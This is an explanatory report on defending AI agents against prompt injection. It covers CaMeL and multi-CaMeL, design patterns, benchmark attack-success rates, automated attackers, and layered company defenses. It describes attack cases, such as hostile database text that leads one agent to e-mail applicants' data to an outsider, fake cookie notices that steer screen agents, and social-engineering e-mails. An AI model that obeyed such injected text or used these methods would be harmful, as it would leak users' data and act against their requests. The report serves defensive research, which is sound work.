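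Untrusted text can't add an action to the agent's plan, a property security engineers call control-flow integrity, but it can still change the values its actions use. If the document causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, the orchestrator will send the report there.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a check on those values. Its privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. If a user asks the agent to pay the latest bill from a print shop, the program might look like this in simplified form:

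`bill = find_latest_email("print shop")`

`details = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", bill)`

`send_payment(details.account, details.amount)`

CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs this program, attaches labels called capabilities to each value. The labels record where the value came from and who may receive it, and they stay with the value when the program copies it or combines it with others. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter evaluates security policies, which are small Python functions, each time the program is about to call a tool.

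In this example, an instruction in the e-mail to forward the user's mail has no effect, because the program contains no line that forwards anything. But a fraudster who imitates the print shop can still supply a false account number. A policy could stop that payment by requiring the user's approval for any account number that comes from an e-mail. Someone has to write that policy, and a policy that is too strict will also interrupt genuine payments.

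According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo and kept task performance comparable to an undefended agent's. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of utility as comparatively modest and CaMeL as much more secure than spotlighting or repeating the user's request. CaMeL doesn't require retraining the language model, so it also works with commercial models whose weights are secret.

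The guarantee depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes the use of Python because its flexible types and error handling make it harder to track where information goes. It proposes a stricter language with the labels built into its types. CaMeLoT instead adds temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, to verify plans before they run.

### When one agent instructs another

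Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, with one assigning tasks to the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can then fail even if every agent uses CaMeL. They built a system of three agents, one to read a database, one to send messages, and one to coordinate the work. The user asked the system to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants' details, and the database contained a hostile instruction.

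The database agent and the coordinating agent treated the hostile text as data, and their plans didn't change. But the coordinating agent inserted the summary into a sentence asking the messaging agent to send it. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planning model followed the hostile instruction and added a step that e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The text became dangerous when its context changed, much as a string from DOMPurify could become dangerous when moved from one HTML element to another.

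The repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, like a parameterized query. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared the designs on a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, using five language models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate suggests that the benchmark's attacks seldom exploited the gap, but Peters-Gill and colleagues' example shows that an attacker who knows about it can. Multi-CaMeL also reduced utility, though only modestly for the strongest models. The tests used no security policies, so the results measure whether hostile text can change a plan, not whether it can change the values in it.

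### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that clicks through websites needs information from the screen, but CaMeL's planner has no access to it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner write a program with branches for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A quarantined model answers questions about the screen, and the interpreter uses the answers to choose a branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo.

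According to the abstract, the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defense, and a task counted as solved if any of five plans worked. With a single plan, the share was 28.4%. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Fides, a similar design that calls the planner again after every step, used 29.6 times as many.

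Hostile content on the screen could not add an action, but it could mislead the quarantined model into choosing the wrong branch, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site. The researchers tried two extra checks, one that compared the screen with the page's underlying structure and one that asked an independent model, and found attacks that got past both. CaMeL's usual policies can refuse a payment to an unknown account, but they help little here because a click on a given point of the screen may have any effect.

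### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to restrict an agent, including the dual-model pattern and the kind of program that CaMeL writes. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of several fixed actions and never reads the results. | Choose among the fixed actions, if the attacker wrote the request. |
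| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. | Change what goes into those calls, such as the text of an e-mail. |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call handles each document and returns a restricted answer. | Get a hostile document wrongly classified. |
| Dual model | The planning model handles untrusted values only by name. | Change the values behind the names. |
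| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before the agent reads any untrusted text. | Change the values that the program processes. |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer. | Influence the steps before the removal, such as a database search. |

Context minimization addresses hostile text in the user's own request, a threat that the other designs mostly leave open. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot can turn the request into a search for current offers, and the software then deletes the request, so the model writes its answer from the search results alone.

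A fixed plan is not always safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may only find and move files. Hostile text could still lead it to find confidential files and move them to a public drive, because both commands are in the plan. For that job they prefer the dual-model or map-reduce pattern, in which a separate model call processes each file and returns a restricted answer.

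"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language models are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees, so it looks for more limited agents that can still do useful work. It applies its patterns to ten kinds of agent, from a booking assistant to a medical chatbot, but only as designs, without measuring their security or utility.

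### Tasks that depend on a stranger's words

These designs work best when the user's request determines what the agent has to do. Sending today's schedule to the boss takes the same steps whatever the calendar contains. But if the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list that a colleague e-mailed, a planner that isn't allowed to read the list can't plan the steps. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of both CaMeL and Fides.

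A milder version of the problem arises whenever an agent must read one result before choosing its next step. For example, an agent that answers questions from a database often checks whether its first search found enough, and searches again if it didn't. For databases that may contain hostile text, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the model write its searches and analysis in advance and never read the results. The agent can still answer simple questions, but it can no longer judge whether its answer is complete.

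A developer can sometimes make such a task safer by limiting the choices. The to-do list could draw its items from a fixed menu, as in the eight-category example, but it would then leave out a colleague's unusual request. The agent could also ask the user to approve each step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive user may miss data hidden in an e-mail as invisible characters.

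Writing tasks are also difficult to protect. When an agent drafts a reply to a stranger's e-mail, the quarantined model has to read that e-mail and produce free text. The planner can handle the draft by name without reading it, but the draft may still contain a false statement, private information from the user's other mail, or a new injection aimed at the recipient's agent. CaMeL's policies can restrict who receives the draft, but they can't establish that its contents are true.

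## What can be said for filtering despite this record?

The designs with proofs do not cover a lot of open-ended work, such as answering a stranger's e-mail. Companies sell agents that do this work anyway and protect them with training, filters and limits on what the agent may do. Any of these can fail, but a language model differs from a browser in ways that may make filtering more useful than it was on the web.

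### A model can ignore what the filter missed

If a sanitizer lets a working script through, the browser runs it every time, because the browser follows fixed rules. A language model may read an injected instruction and ignore it, so an attack on an agent has to get past the filter and also work on the model. If the filter misses 10% of attacks and the model on its own would follow 10%, only 1% succeed, assuming the two failures are independent. The true figure will probably be higher, since wording that gets past one language model often works on another.

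AI companies can also retrain the model that reads the text, whereas the developers of HTML sanitizers had to take browsers as they were. Google DeepMind (2025) had an automated attacker write injections for realistic scenarios, then trained Gemini to ignore the injections and carry out the user's original request. It reports a much lower attack success rate and no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

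### Success rates for the models of late 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) gives the most detailed figures. Some come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. Its partners included the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes. Gray Swan selected 1,804 competition entries that worked on many models. The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

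| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The Claude models ran without safeguards designed against prompt injection. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic has an interest in publishing a comparison in which its own models do best, but Gray Swan ran the tests.

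The results depend heavily on which attacks the benchmark contains. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. The rate is now 4.8% on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Gray Swan also changed how it tested the Claude models, which may account for part of the increase.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap for an earlier model. Sanitizers for fetched text deal with indirect injections, which GPT-6 Sol failed to resist 2.87% of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds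 of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

SecurityWeek gives older figures for an adaptive attack on Google's models, in which the attacker repeatedly generated injections, tested them, and developed the promising ones. In an e-mail scenario, the success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which is a real improvement, though more than half of the attacks still worked.

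Newer models have appeared since these tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November.

### A stronger attacker against the same model

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

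For the same reason, Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the new ones. Anthropic reports the results with and without its prompt injection probes, which inspect the output of tools before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The probes are detectors and don't rewrite the text, but they show what a filter can add to a trained model. For browser use, Anthropic took attacks that had worked on an older model and tried them on the new one. These are the results for Fable 5.1:

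| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without → with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without → with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first version of Shade | 200 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

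The safeguards in the first three rows are the probes. In the browser test, Anthropic used its auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

The probes cut the stronger version of Shade's success rate per attempt more than fourfold, so it needed more attempts on average to succeed. But with 200 attempts per scenario, it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes.

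The training of the attacker mattered even more. In the same scenarios against Opus 5 without probes, the first version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger version in 90.93%. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers usually don't know the exact task and can't practice on it hundreds of times. That is fair, but the difference between the two results still shows that a low success rate on an older test depends on the attacker as well as the model.

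Fable 5.1 runs behind classifiers that look for misuse, and when the one for cyberattacks flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the coding tests, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, and all of the stronger Shade's successes came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. This is good evidence for training, though the classifier may have diverted the more aggressive attacks and left Fable 5.1 with easier ones. The safeguard against misuse also sent hostile text to a more vulnerable model, much as browser filters could make safe pages vulnerable by editing them. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

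The absence of successful attacks in the browser test is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if all 1,100 attempts had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.27%, at the 95% confidence level. The attacks were also not tailored to auto mode.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

By the formula already applied to CommandSans, an attacker with a 1% chance of success at each independent attempt has about a 63% chance (`1 − 0.99^100`) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If a filter stops nine in ten of the attacks that would have worked, the chance per attempt falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to about 10%. The attacker then needs about 1,000 attempts to get back to 63%. At low rates like these, a filter that cuts the success rate tenfold makes the attacker send about ten times as many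 messages for the same chance of success.

Real attempts are seldom independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overstates the danger when some targets are much easier than others. With the probes on, the first version of Shade succeeded in 2.05% of attempts. At that rate, 200 independent attempts on each of the 40 scenarios would have broken about 39 of them, but Shade broke only 18, with its successes concentrated in the easier ones. VentureBeat gives a similar example for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A single attack on the model while it operated a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time. Eight independent attempts at that rate would have raised the success rate to about 79%, but the real attacker needed 200 attempts to reach that level.

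The formula also fails when an attacker resends the same message. If a filter always classifies identical text the same way, 100 copies are no more likely to get through than one.

An average success rate understates the danger when attackers learn from their failures or test messages on their own subscription. A 1% success rate might mean that every message works one time in 100, or that one message in 100 works every time. In the second case, an attacker who has found that message can send it to strangers and almost always succeed. Anthropic points out that an attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, since one e-mail sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarizes it and follows its instructions.

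Defenders can also interrupt the sequence. David C recommends logging what the model reads, writes and does, because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and failed tool calls may reveal the early attempts. This works only if someone is monitoring the account where those attempts are made. The victim's company won't see an attacker practicing on a private account, although the AI provider might.

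### A filter that understands the text

Web filters matched characters or compared trees, and none could recognize the same request in different words. A filter built on a language model often can, so its developers don't have to list every phrase an attacker might use. This substantial advantage is probably why DataFilter could remove unfamiliar kinds of injection.

But an attacker can write a message whose meaning looks ordinary. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with false but plausible stories. Its example is an e-mail that outside researchers reported in 2025. The e-mail appeared to follow up on a company restructuring, listed some routine tasks, and claimed that the recipient's assistant was authorized to submit an employee's details to a compliance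 system. In tests with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time.

OpenAI says that "AI firewalls", which classify incoming text as attacks or normal content, usually miss such fully developed attacks. It argues that recognizing them is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI gives no detection rates, but its argument fits the results for false claims of permission.

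More context should help. A filter with access to the user's request, the company's address book and its list of approved services could detect that the supposed compliance system is unknown. However, ordinary software would do that check more reliably than a language model. A filter that interprets text may also follow instructions in it, as the paraphrasing model did.

### Limits on what the agent can do

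A script injected into a web page can act as soon as the browser runs it, but an agent acts through tool calls that ordinary software carries out. Developers therefore have a chance to block a harmful action even after an injection has succeeded.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer support employee who can give refunds. The business trains the employee to notice customers who lie to get one, but its software also caps the amount, which limits the loss from any one mistake. OpenAI applies the same thinking to ChatGPT by looking for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the system (such as a stranger's e-mail), and a sink, an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (such as opening a web address that could carry data away).

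Most attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to send secrets from a conversation to a third party. OpenAI says most of those it knows of fail because the trained model refuses. For the rest, it uses a tool called Safe Url, which is designed to detect when information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. The same mechanism covers page visits in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches in its Deep Research tool.

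These limits are probably the best protection available to a general-purpose agent, but they have gaps. Software can enforce a cap on refunds exactly, but a tool that must recognize private information can make mistakes. Users may approve a transfer without reading it. Some harm also requires no action by the agent, as when a false statement on a web page ends up in a summary and the user believes it.

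This argument also supports limiting actions more than filtering text. If the limits hold, they prevent the worst outcome without the filter. A filter can still help the agent finish more of its legitimate tasks, as SPILLWAY's sanitizer did. It can also reduce the number of confirmation requests, and people are more likely to read requests they seldom see.

### Raising the cost of an attack

Google says its defenses force attackers to use methods that are easier to identify or that take more resources. There is good evidence that current defenses stop crude attacks. AI4I (2026), an Italian institute for industrial AI, tested leading models against jailbreaks. Disguises based on fixed templates, such as ciphers and role-play, worked at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all the successes came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after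 each refusal, and these usually worked within one or two revisions. The tests weren't about injection, but they suggest that the defenses stop the easiest attacks and that the next easiest don't take much more effort.

The extra work a filter creates deters some attackers more than others. At the measured rates, and if attempts are independent, the stronger Shade would need on average about eight tries per success with the probes and about two without. That would deter a person who had to write each message by hand. Six more tries take an automated attacker very little effort, and that effort is even more worthwhile if one successful message can be reused on many victims.

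Even so, most attackers are not well equipped, and many will move on to an easier target. Supporters of browser XSS filters had no count of the real attacks those filters stopped. AI companies could count such attacks more easily because they process the text on their own servers.

At a large scale, even a very low success rate lets some attacks through. AI4I makes this point about products with millions of interactions a day. If strangers sent a million hostile messages to a product with a filter and 0.1% worked, 1,000 attacks would succeed. Without the filter, 10,000 might have succeeded, so the filter would have prevented a great deal of harm and still left a serious problem.

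### What the companies deploy

The large providers all combine several defenses. Besides training its models, Google described five in Gemini in 2025:

- classifiers that look for injections in incoming content
- reminders to the model about security
- a sanitizer for Markdown, together with the removal of suspicious web addresses
- requests for the user's confirmation
- notices that tell users about an attack that Gemini has dealt with

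The Markdown sanitizer is closer to a web sanitizer than to the other filters for language, because Markdown has a definite syntax. Its developers can therefore work out what to remove, although EchoLeak showed that they can miss one of the ways to write a link.

Microsoft similarly combines classifiers, marked text and fixed rules. Auto mode, now the default in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has two layers. One inspects what comes in and the other inspects what the agent is about to do, so an attack has to defeat both. Both are classifiers, however, and neither provides the kind of guarantee that a fixed cap on refunds does.

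The companies also look for new attacks. Google catalogs attacks found through internal and external programs and updates its defenses. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that searches for working attacks so that OpenAI can fix the weaknesses before criminals find them. The companies can apply these fixes themselves, which is an advantage over the early web, where a site's owner had to install every repair.

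Nolan reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that OpenAI has said prompt injection against AI browsers may never be solved. OpenAI does expect a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, though using such a model may not always be practical or affordable. Willison (2025) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who wrote in August 2025 that no agentic AI system was secure against these attacks.

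Some security vendors promise more. David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and advises them to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk. The organization that runs the agent still has to manage the remaining risk.

### Reducing risk and drawing a boundary

Whether a filter is safe to use depends largely on whether the developer treats it as a security boundary, meaning a barrier that the rest of the system relies on.

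An imperfect filter can still be worth using when each failure adds only a little to the loss. Suppose software caps each refund the support agent gives at $50, dishonest customers send 1,000 hostile messages a month, and 1% of them work. The company loses at most $500 a month. A filter that halves the success rate saves up to $250 of that, which may well justify its cost.

Now suppose the same agent can also send the whole customer database to any address. At a 1% success rate, at least one of 1,000 independent attempts is almost certain to work, and the first success does nearly all the damage. Halving the rate to 0.5% still leaves a more than 99% chance that at least one attempt works. The company should remove the agent's access to the database or its ability to send data to unknown addresses, even if the filter has never failed a test.
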